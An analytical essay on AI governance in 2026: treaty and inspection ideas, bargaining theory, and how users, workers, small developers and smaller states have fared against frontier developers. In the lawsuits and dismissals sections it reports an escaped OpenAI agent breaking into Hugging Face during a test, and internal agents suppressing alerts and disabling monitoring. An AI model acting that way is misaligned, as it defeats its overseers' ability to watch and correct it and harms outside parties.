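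Joint development would deal with that temptation directly if the United States and China took part, because neither could gain a lead over a project it belonged to. However, they would have to share their most valuable secrets, and a single project could give its directors enormous power. The Uppsala proposal leaves both countries out, so they would not have to share their secrets. It could make its members less dependent on the two countries, but another serious competitor would probably increase the pressure on everyone to hurry.

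An inspection body is the institution most relevant to a speed limit, but the UN may be a poor place to set up such a body. Chatham House observes that the UN generally can't override its members and tends to settle on the weakest terms all of them will accept. The two leading countries could instead negotiate between themselves and invite others to join later. That would probably be quicker, but everyone else would have to accept terms they hadn't negotiated.

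In 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on unacceptable uses and behaviours of AI. With less than a month to go, the United States and China have agreed only on talks, warnings and general principles.

### Is nuclear arms control a good guide?

People often look to nuclear weapons for evidence that bitter rivals can limit a dangerous technology. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports disagreement about whether the comparison clarifies strategic competition in AI or distracts from what is new about it. He also notes that several nuclear treaties have collapsed in recent years. Another, New START, expired in February 2026.

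History shows that rivals can begin cooperating without much trust. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and relied mainly on satellites to check, because Moscow would not accept inspectors. They accepted extensive inspections of each other's missile sites only in 1987. An early AI agreement could cover only what each side can see from outside, such as the number of very large data centres. But the superpowers took 15 years to move from satellites to inspectors, and AI may change too quickly for an agreement to develop that slowly.

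The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within about a month. In 1991, its inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. Inspectors then gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. An AI inspectorate would need such powers from the start.

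The strongest objection to the nuclear analogy is that AI has no fixed threshold comparable to 8 kilograms of plutonium. The amount of computing power needed for a dangerous model falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would permit models as capable as those that once needed 8 × 10²⁶. The parties would have to keep renegotiating the limit and settle each time who gives up more.

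AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A country that steals a bomb design still has to obtain the plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights can run it on ordinary AI chips, even if the original is destroyed. A treaty on AI would therefore have to cover both training and security against theft.

Small violations may also matter more than they did in nuclear arms control. During the Cold War, a few hidden warheads made little difference to countries that each had thousands and could retaliate after an attack. American officials therefore considered verification effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. If AI systems can improve their successors, a few months of secret progress might grow into a decisive lead, so verification would have to catch much smaller violations.

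In some ways biological weapons are a closer comparison, because the same laboratories can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same chips can run a harmless chatbot or train a dangerous model. The 1972 treaty banning them had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. Negotiators later spent years on a system of checks, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because inspectors might have exposed American companies' commercial secrets, an objection AI developers would share.

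The ban on chemical weapons offers a partial answer. Its inspectors visit commercial plants, where owners may cover sensitive equipment and restrict what the inspectors see if they show in another way that they are complying. This works partly because a chemical sample can reveal a banned substance without revealing how the plant makes its legal products. Inspectors of AI development do not yet have a comparable test that reveals a forbidden training run without revealing anything else.

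In some ways, AI is easier to control than warheads. A few companies make most of the world's advanced chips, and building a rival supply takes years. A warhead in storage also poses little danger to its owner, while a state that secretly trains a model it can't control may become its first victim. If both governments came to believe that, *G* would shrink, and a modest chance of detection might be enough to deter cheating.

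## Why do weaker parties often get poor terms?

The governments that signed the September declaration could ask for a say over frontier AI, but most had little to offer or withhold. Users, employees and small developers are often in a similar position. Economists and philosophers have tried to explain why such parties can get poor terms even when nobody forces a deal on them or wants to harm them.

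### What each side can fall back on

Suppose two parties can produce 100 units by working together. If they fail to agree, the stronger one gets 40 and the weaker one gets 10. These amounts are their fallbacks, and an agreement adds the remaining 50. In the solution proposed by John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the parties choose the division that gives the largest product of their gains over their fallbacks. If the stronger party gets *x*, that product is

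(*x* − 40)(90 − *x*), which is largest when *x* = 65.

The shares are therefore 65 and 35. Each party gains 25, and the product of their gains is 625. If they split the units 60 to 40 instead, the gains are 20 and 30, and the product is 600.

Nash derived this rule from four axioms. The first is that the parties leave nothing undivided. The second is that parties in identical positions get equal shares. The third is that the scale used to measure each party's benefits does not affect the outcome. The fourth is that removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice. The example needs only the first three. If we measure each party's benefits from its fallback, the two positions are identical, so each party must get half of the 50.

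Different axioms can give different shares. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a rule that makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could gain. In this example, that rule also gives 65 and 35. But suppose the weaker party has no use for more than 40 units. Nash's shares stay the same, because that party was getting only 35. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the shares become 71.25 and 28.75, because the weaker party can now gain at most 30 while the stronger can still gain 50.

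Attitudes to risk also affect the terms, and Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, finds that the more risk-averse side gets a smaller share. Suppose the weaker party values a gain at its square root, so that a gain four times as large is worth only twice as much to it. Its share under Nash's rule then falls from 35 to about 27. A small company that would go bankrupt without a deal has good reason to be this cautious, and a large company that knows this can offer it less.

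This result isn't necessarily fair. Suppose both parties originally had fallbacks of 25, which would have given them 50 units each, and one then stole 15 from the other. The fallbacks are now 40 and 10, and the calculation gives 65 and 35, just as it would if the stronger party had earned its advantage. Nash's solution describes what bargainers might agree to given their fallbacks, but it doesn't account for whether they acquired those fallbacks fairly.

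### When the old situation is no longer available

In Nash's example, the weaker party can always refuse and keep its 10. In *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (1999), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that strong parties can sometimes remove the option of keeping things as they are. He calls this "go-it-alone power" and thinks it applies to companies and individuals as well as to states.

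Suppose a small developer earns 35 by selling models without an outside audit. The largest developers then adopt a common audit standard, and big customers start to insist on it. The small developer can now earn 20 without an audit, or 28 with one after paying for the audit. It joins because 28 is more than 20, but it is 7 worse off than before the standard was adopted. An observer who saw only that the developer had joined voluntarily might wrongly conclude that it had benefited from the standard.

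This works only if the strong parties can go ahead profitably without the weak one. If the strong parties need some weak parties to take part, the weak parties could refuse together. Suppose the standard will fail unless at least one of two small developers adopts it. The table gives the payoff to one of these developers.

| | The other refuses | The other joins |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | 35 | 20 |
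| It joins | 30 | 28 |

This is a stag hunt, so the two small developers can each keep their 35 if each trusts the other to refuse. But the large developers can promise a bonus of 6 to any small developer that joins alone. A developer that joins alone then gets 36, and joining is better whatever the other does. Both join and get 28 each, and the large developers never have to pay the bonus because neither joined alone.

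Gruber's main example among trade agreements is NAFTA, between the United States, Canada and Mexico. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (Gruber, 1999) argues that nobody coerced the Canadian and Mexican governments, which intensely disliked the arrangement but joined because they feared being left behind. A later chapter on Europe's monetary system, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2004), argues that the system's architects were able to take away the option of keeping the previous status quo.

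Such cases are hard to prove. Nobody can observe how Mexico would have fared if the old situation had continued, and a government may exaggerate its reluctance to get better terms. Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* praises Gruber's insights into why states join international institutions but disagrees with his explanation of why these institutions have multiplied. Gruber's argument is still a good reason not to treat a state's decision to join as proof that it benefits.

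### Unequal conventions without ill will

Parties with equal fallbacks can also end up with unequal shares. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner 2017) and *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) model a large group and a small group whose members meet in pairs to divide 10 units. In one version, each person demands 4, 5 or 6 units. If the demands total 10 or less, both people get what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Nobody is prejudiced, but people can tell which group a partner belongs to, and they learn from experience what to demand from each group.

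At first, neither group knows what the other will demand. Against someone equally likely to make any of the three demands, asking for 4 always succeeds, asking for 5 succeeds two thirds of the time and earns 3.3 on average, and asking for 6 earns only 2 on average. The group that adapts faster therefore tends to settle on 4. The slower group has hardly changed its behavior by then, and it gradually learns that demanding 6 works. After that, a member of the fast group who asks for 5 gets nothing, so the unequal convention is an equilibrium.

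The small group adapts faster because its members meet the other group more often. If one person in five belongs to the small group and people meet at random, its members have 80 percent of their meetings with the large group, while members of the large group have only 20 percent of theirs with the small one. Learning to deal with the other group is therefore much more urgent for the small group.

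In Bruner's simulations, groups of equal size settled on an even split nearly 60 percent of the time, and otherwise each was equally likely to get the larger share. When one group made up only 1 percent of the population, it got the smaller share about 62 percent of the time and the larger share less than 7 percent. O'Connor found the same disadvantage for small groups among simulated people who remember only their recent meetings. The disadvantage grew when these people were risk-averse, or when some already expected the large group to get more.

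The effect can also disappear or reverse:

- If the lowest demand is very low, conceding is no longer attractive. When the choices are 2, 5 and 8, asking for 8 earns 2.7 on average against a random partner, while asking for 2 earns only 2. The small group now has a slight advantage, although O'Connor found that an even split was the most likely result.
- In a game like the common-rule game, where the parties only have to match, there is no safe concession. The small group's best reply to random behavior is its own favorite rule, and the large group later follows. A group making up 5 percent of the population got its favorite more than 64 percent of the time in Bruner's simulations.
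- If the same fraction of each group reconsiders its behavior in every period, neither group adapts faster, and Bruner found no effect.
- If people often mistake which group a partner belongs to, an even split becomes much more likely. For a minority of 25 percent, an error rate above 5 percent was enough.

Competition may also favor a minority. The Tinbergen Institute describes a laboratory experiment in which minority members earned more than the majority when people competed and less when they cooperated. People put more effort into dealing with the majority in both settings, so majority members faced tougher rivals when competing and had more helpful partners when cooperating.

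In these models, the terms each side gets depend on how fast each side adapts, and group size is only one influence on that speed. The models therefore don't imply that developers, being few, must get poor terms from their many users. O'Connor cites work by the economist Peyton Young in which the side with the longer memory does better because it reacts less to the other side's occasional mistakes. A company with records of millions of sales can ignore one lost customer, but the customer has to respond to the terms on offer. Bruner claims only that unequal conventions can arise without prejudice, not that most real ones did.

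Such conventions can get worse when one party has a better fallback than the other. Bruner and O'Connor modelled academic collaborations in which one partner had less to lose if the work failed, and found that the other partner could end up with a worse deal.

### Why large groups are often poorly organised

Weak parties could hold out for better terms if they acted together, but this takes time and money. In *Collective action* (2008), the economist Mancur Olson summarises a theory he first published in 1965. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. Each member of a group of ten equal members gets only a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, and this share falls to a millionth in a group of a million.

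Suppose a rule would bring five companies $20 million each and cost 100 million users $2 each. The users would lose $200 million in total, twice what the companies would gain. If a successful campaign for the rule costs $10 million, any one of the companies would profit even if it paid for the campaign alone. A user who spent $5 to oppose the rule would lose money even if that $5 decided the result.

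Large groups can overcome this with what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalize those who don't. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment, and some American farm organizations collect dues from the rebates farmers get from cooperatives. Unemployed people have no such means of organizing. Olson concludes that collective action tends to favor those who are already well placed.

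Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of group size*, objects that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. Women and Black Americans, for example, have built much larger movements in the United States than Armenian Americans have. A campaign may need only a small committed minority. If one user in 10,000 cares enough to take part, 100 million users will supply 10,000 campaigners. A small minority is most likely to be enough when the campaign costs about the same however many people benefit, as a court case does. Size is therefore a handicap mainly when nearly everyone has to contribute, or when nobody has a large enough stake to start.

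### What can improve a weak party's terms

Under Nash's rule, a party gains half a unit for every unit that its own fallback rises or the other side's falls. The table applies some common protections to the example with fallbacks of 40 and 10. The sizes of the changes are illustrative.

| Protection | What changes | Stronger party gets | Weaker party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 65 | 35 |
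| Exit | The weaker party's fallback rises to 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Collective organisation | The stronger party's fallback falls to 20 | 55 | 45 |
| Legal right to at least 45 | Lower offers become unlawful | 55 | 45 |
| Liability | The stronger party's fallback falls to 30 | 60 | 40 |

Being able to leave helps a weaker party if it has somewhere better to go. A customer that can move to another supplier without losing its data has a better fallback in negotiations, even if it never moves. But the right to leave helps little if every supplier offers the same poor terms.

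Weaker parties can get better terms by organising, because this worsens the other side's fallback. A company can easily replace one customer or employee, but it may not be able to replace all of them at once. Caprice and Rey describe how independent European supermarkets formed buying alliances to get better terms from suppliers. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, similarly warned that middle powers would be "part of the menu" unless they formed a bargaining coalition (Toda Peace Institute, *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disrupted*, 2026). Such a coalition has to hold together when the other side offers individual members separate deals, like the bonus for joining alone in the earlier example.

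A legal right can help a weaker party by removing its option to accept less. *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* cites the minimum wage, which stops workers from undercutting each other. In Nautilus' *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor also argues for explicit rules that stop inequity from mattering. But a right can be set too high. If the law in the example guaranteed the weaker party 65, the stronger party could get only 35 from a deal, so it would refuse the deal and keep its 40, leaving the weaker party with 10.

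Liability makes it more expensive to ignore people. In the table, the stronger party would gain 40 by acting alone, but it has a one in four chance of causing harm and having to pay 40 in damages, so its fallback is worth only 30. Liability can also protect people who are not part of the negotiation, provided they can prove who harmed them and the company can afford to pay.

The effects of transparency are less predictable. If the weaker party thinks the other side's fallback is 40 when it is 20, it may accept 35 when it could have held out for 45. Publishing the terms that others received can correct such mistakes, and a company that treats people badly can lose customers if this becomes public. But transparency can also expose weakness. If the stronger party learns that the weaker one's fallback is 0 instead of 10, it has a reason to offer 30 instead of 35.

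A veto is the most direct way to counter go-it-alone power. If the small developer in Gruber's situation could block the new standard, it would keep its 35 by refusing, so the others would have to offer it at least that much. Miller, Montero and Vanberg argue in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* that a good fallback is valuable when agreement must be unanimous, because its holder can veto any offer that falls short of it. If a majority is enough, the others may leave out a party that needs a better offer before it will agree.

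### When too many parties can say no

Vetoes also make bad situations harder to change. If ten parties must all agree to a safety rule, and each is independently 90 percent likely to accept it, the chance that it passes is only 35 percent. A party that likes the rule may still refuse in the hope of a side payment, and if several do this, a useful agreement can fail even though everyone prefers it to no agreement. Carnegie Council's *Every Nation For Itself* reports the political scientist Ian Bremmer's view that many countries are now strong enough to block international action, but none can change the status quo.

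Organised groups can cause a similar problem inside a country. In later work described by Econlib, Olson argued that lobbies accumulate as countries age, and that small ones often win privileges at the public's expense. Helping more groups organise could therefore give weak parties a voice but also make any reform harder to pass.

One compromise is to require broad but not unanimous support. If eight of the ten parties are enough, the chance that the rule passes rises from 35 to 93 percent. But the two parties that can be outvoted may be the weakest ones, so they would need other protection, such as a right to compensation. Compensation lets a useful project go ahead while making its supporters pay for the losses they impose. It is a poor substitute for a veto if the project might kill people, because no later payment could make up for the deaths.

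## How have users, employees, small developers and smaller states fared?

Few of the people affected by frontier AI can veto it, and most can't hold out for better terms, as parties in bargaining theory can. Some have won concessions anyway, usually because they controlled something a company needed, such as labour or water, or because a public authority took up their case.

### Users in court

Users who say that ChatGPT harmed them want OpenAI to compensate them and make the product safer. A single user has little power over a company with hundreds of millions of users. But American consumer protection laws let state attorneys general sue on behalf of the public, and states can afford long cases.

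Florida sued OpenAI first, on 1 June 2026, making ten claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). British Columbia followed in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Eight more American states sued on 14 October, and Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists their demands. California sued on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

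| Who sued | Main allegation | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks | Penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits, and personal liability for Sam Altman |
| Eight states | ChatGPT endangers children and reinforces delusions, and OpenAI misled people about its safety | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages, and in some cases limits on self-improving models |
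| California | OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards | Changes to OpenAI's business practices, and surrender of profits from the risky ones |

These claims remain allegations. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers and that they use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). All the incidents in the eight states' complaints may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers (Associated Press, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

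Users may already have gained something from lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. The version for teenagers came two months after Florida's suit. OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and legislators, so we can't credit the lawsuits alone.

The states' best precedent is their litigation against Meta over harm to children, in which 42 attorneys general took part in 2023. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. It then quickly urged competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has responded to lawsuits against it by asking for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company that expects a court to restrict it has good reason to want the same restrictions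 on its rivals, so a lawsuit against one developer can create support for a rule that covers them all.

The states had to defend their power to bring these cases. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general signed a letter opposing a plan to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out. The letter was probably only part of the reason, since the attorneys general had allies in both parties. The Senate's duty-of-care draft could still take away some of the states' power to bring such cases.

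### What a court can repair or prevent

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and most people whom an escaped AI agent might harm likewise have no connection to its developer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public. His complaint draws partly on OpenAI's disclosures. In early October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

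OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. Even if that is no defence, Bonta's suit can have only a limited effect, because an order against OpenAI would not make other developers' agents any safer. Some of the eight states also want limits on self-improving models, but these would bind only OpenAI, and its rivals could carry on developing such models.

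Courts are also slow. The states needed almost three years to get their settlement from Meta, while frontier developers release new models every few months. A court can act faster by issuing a temporary order, but it would first need convincing evidence of danger, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

The threat of damages can prevent harm before any case begins, but it works poorly for the largest dangers. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion on prevention.

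Not every remedy compensates the victims. If OpenAI surrendered some of its profits to California, that would discourage it from taking similar risks, but Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

Outsiders have had some influence over OpenAI without going to trial. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company dropped a plan to end its non-profit's control over the business. Civic groups and former employees had campaigned against the plan. But a year later, a coalition of over 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the final deal, saying it did not adequately protect the charitable mission, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

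### What the public wants and who wrote the accord

In a late September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too quickly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, too small to change the overall result.

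CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Similarly, in the September poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Trump's main argument against slowing down is competition with China.

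Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, the day after the interviews ended. Stan and Gold trace the accord to a draft by Mark Zuckerberg. Nobody signed for users, workers, smaller developers or the communities that host data centres. The only elected people involved were politicians, and 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

The accord still gives the public part of what it asked for, because it is meant to keep models under human control. But it does not address speed, on which the majority disagreed with the president. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race could reduce the risks.

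A poll doesn't measure what people would give up to act on their opinions. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still choose the newest chatbot or vote on other issues. Voters also lacked an obvious way to express that view in November's elections, since 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. As Olson's theory of collective action predicts, it was much easier for six companies with a lot at stake to take part in negotiations than for a majority whose members each had only a little to gain or lose.

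### Employees

There are far fewer employees than users, and they are much harder for developers to replace. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The board had no fallback, and Altman was back within five days. This is strong evidence that employees have power when they act together, although here they used it to restore a chief executive rather than to slow him down.

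Employees have also won more freedom to speak. In May 2024, journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI had used these agreements for years but dropped the condition within days of the reports, so publicity was almost certainly the cause.

The following month, current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and to stop punishing those who warned the public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). California later wrote a weaker version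 of some of the employees' demands into law.

The July 2026 statement on pacing had many more supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). That made it safe to sign but also a weaker test of employees' power, since many signatories were asking for something their employers said they wanted too. The signatories also did not threaten to stop work.

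Washington has done little of what they asked beyond agreeing to talks with China. The statement may have had more influence on the chief executives who backed pacing in September, but the break-in alone could explain much of their change of position.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". An investigation had found that they violated policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations in detail.

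The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

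Outsiders can't tell who is right because neither side has published the messages. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator useful information, and a company might enforce the rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing.

According to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026), the three wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a cautious employee who isn't sure what they are allowed to say may now ask for permission before answering an evaluator's question, or say nothing. That would weaken the audits OpenAI has promised under the accord, since evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look.

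Two months earlier, on 3 August, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) had written to Altman about the break-in. They demanded that no OpenAI employee face punishment for whistleblowing, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They also told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The letter could not compel OpenAI to do either. Seven of the 15 states had sued before the letter or have done so since.

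Existing law might not help the researchers much. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the Act. If they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

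That protection is strong, but it covers an employee's report only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. California's law therefore protects a researcher who reports a danger to the government better than one who explains it to the auditor the company hired. Adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients would be a small change, and particularly useful now that six companies have promised to hire auditors.

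The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationally. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations still listed such protections among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

### Small and open-weight developers

Small developers want to compete without hiring a large legal staff. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites two critics, Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The argument rests on fixed costs. If an outside audit costs $2 million regardless of a company's size, that is 0.004 percent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $20 million.

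The best evidence for this comes from a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has been in force since 2018 and applies to companies of almost every size. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that it drove about a third of the apps in Google's store off the market and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that soon after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside companies for services such as advertising and analytics, and the market for those services became 17 percent more concentrated. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, but it would be surprising if all of them had.

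Supporters of frontier safety laws reply that these laws exempt small companies. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and the audit in the example would cost such a developer at most 0.4 percent of that revenue. Even the lighter duties apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That much computing on Nvidia's H100s would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour for each chip. A company that can afford this is not small in the ordinary sense, and it can probably afford to publish a safety document.

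The exemptions seem to answer most of the charge about direct costs, though SB 53 is less than a year old and there is little evidence yet of what companies spend to comply with it. A small company can also face costs despite being exempt, because its customers may insist on the same audit that large developers have. If it grows, it will eventually cross a threshold and lose its exemption.

Small developers have also shown that they can influence the law when they have allies. In 2024, California's legislature passed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but many start-ups and supporters of open-weight AI opposed it. Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, feared liability for what others did with those models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and its replacement, SB 53, imposed much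 lighter requirements. Google, Meta, OpenAI and large investors had also opposed SB 1047, so the veto was not a victory for small developers alone.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection counts against exempting small companies, because a threshold that protects them from unnecessary costs also leaves the public unprotected if one of them builds something dangerous.

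Open-weight developers often have trouble with the type of rule rather than its cost. A company that runs a model on its own computers can shut it down, but a developer that has published the weights can't recall the copies, however much it spends. A law that required every developer to be able to shut down its models could therefore end open release for models above its threshold. That might be justified for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, but it would hurt universities and small companies that build on free models. They would have no say if only the original developers took part in the negotiations.

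The accord is more open than existing laws to the charge that it favors incumbents. Its six signatories are developing common standards, and smaller developers are not represented at their meetings. If a later law or large customers require those standards, smaller developers will have to meet rules that their strongest competitors wrote.

### Communities near data centres

People who live near a planned data centre may worry about water, electricity bills and noise. They have an advantage that users lack, because the developer needs a particular piece of land and often needs local government approval.

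Residents of Tucson, Arizona, used this advantage in 2025 against Project Blue, a $3.6 billion complex that public records linked to Amazon. The developer wanted the city to annex the site so the complex could use city water. After hundreds of people came to public meetings, most of them to object, the city council voted unanimously against annexation in August.

The developer then redesigned the complex to use air cooling, which needs far less water, and pursued the project outside the city limits. In December, state regulators approved its electricity contract. The residents had protected their water supply but could not stop the project or control its power use, because the city could veto only what the developer needed from it.

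Opposition of this kind has become strong enough to worry the White House. Rugaber and colleagues report that, on the day of the accord, Trump said technology executives had agreed to win communities over by giving more money to local schools or helping to reduce energy costs. He also suggested that data centres would have to go overseas or elsewhere if the opposition continued. The offer suggests that communities have some bargaining power, but companies can weaken it by threatening to build elsewhere, since a town that holds out for better terms may lose the project to another town.

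### Workers

Hollywood screenwriters are probably the best-documented case of workers bargaining over AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represented about 11,500 writers, wanted limits on studios' use of AI to write scripts. The studios refused and instead offered yearly meetings to discuss advances in technology. The writers went on strike in May.

The strike lasted 148 days. Under the agreement that ended it, a studio can't require a writer to use AI and must tell writers if material it gives them was generated by AI. The studio can use AI itself but can't treat the output as a writer's work in order to reduce a human writer's pay or credit. The two sides left open whether studios may train AI models on writers' scripts.

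There is unusually good evidence that collective action won the writers better terms, because the studios' first offer is on record and the final agreement gave writers much more. Studios could have replaced a few writers but not nearly all of them. Actors also went on strike in July, which shut down most of the remaining production.

The writers' victory would be hard to repeat in many other jobs. Their guild already existed, covered almost the whole profession, and could penalize members who worked during the strike. Software testers or translators who work for many unconnected clients have no similar organization. The writers' agreement also had no effect on how fast developers build AI, because they bargained with the companies that use it.

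### Smaller states

Governments outside the United States and China want strong models, the chips to run them, and a say in the rules, but they mostly can't secure these alone. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford University, counted only about 30 countries that host data centres specialised for AI. The others must rent computing power abroad, where another government can cut it off.

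American chip policy shows how exposed smaller states are. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that would have let about 18 close allies buy advanced AI chips freely and capped purchases by most other countries, including several members of the EU. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. Some of the affected governments had protested, but so had Nvidia, which wanted to sell them chips. Like the small developers who opposed SB 1047, these governments won with a powerful company on their side.

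The United Arab Emirates did better because it could offer money, cheap energy and land for data centres on a scale few others could match. In the same month, it reached a preliminary agreement that would reportedly let it import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About four fifths were to go to American companies operating there, so the country would host a great deal of computing power without controlling most of it.

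Open-weight models have been a cheaper way to get access. Singapore's national AI programme has adapted models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba to Southeast Asian languages, which large developers tend to neglect. It could do this without negotiating with any of the three companies. But the programme depends on foreign companies continuing to publish strong models, and a safety rule that ended open release would hurt countries like Singapore as well as small developers.

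Most countries have had little part in writing international AI rules. In 2024, a UN advisory body reviewed seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all large, rich democracies, took part in every one, while 118 took part in none.

Smaller states have more influence where each country has one vote. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members come from every region, so countries without a frontier developer now help assess the evidence. The panel can't require anything of companies or governments, which may be why the objectors did not try harder to stop it. The 21 September declaration on frontier AI can't require anything of them either.

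A single government can sometimes win more concessions by controlling access to its own market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after it had added an age check and given users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. Italy was a small part of OpenAI's business, but the order rested on an EU law that authorities in other member states could also enforce, so OpenAI risked losing access to a much larger market if it refused. A small country outside such a bloc would have had less leverage, and OpenAI might have stayed out of its market.
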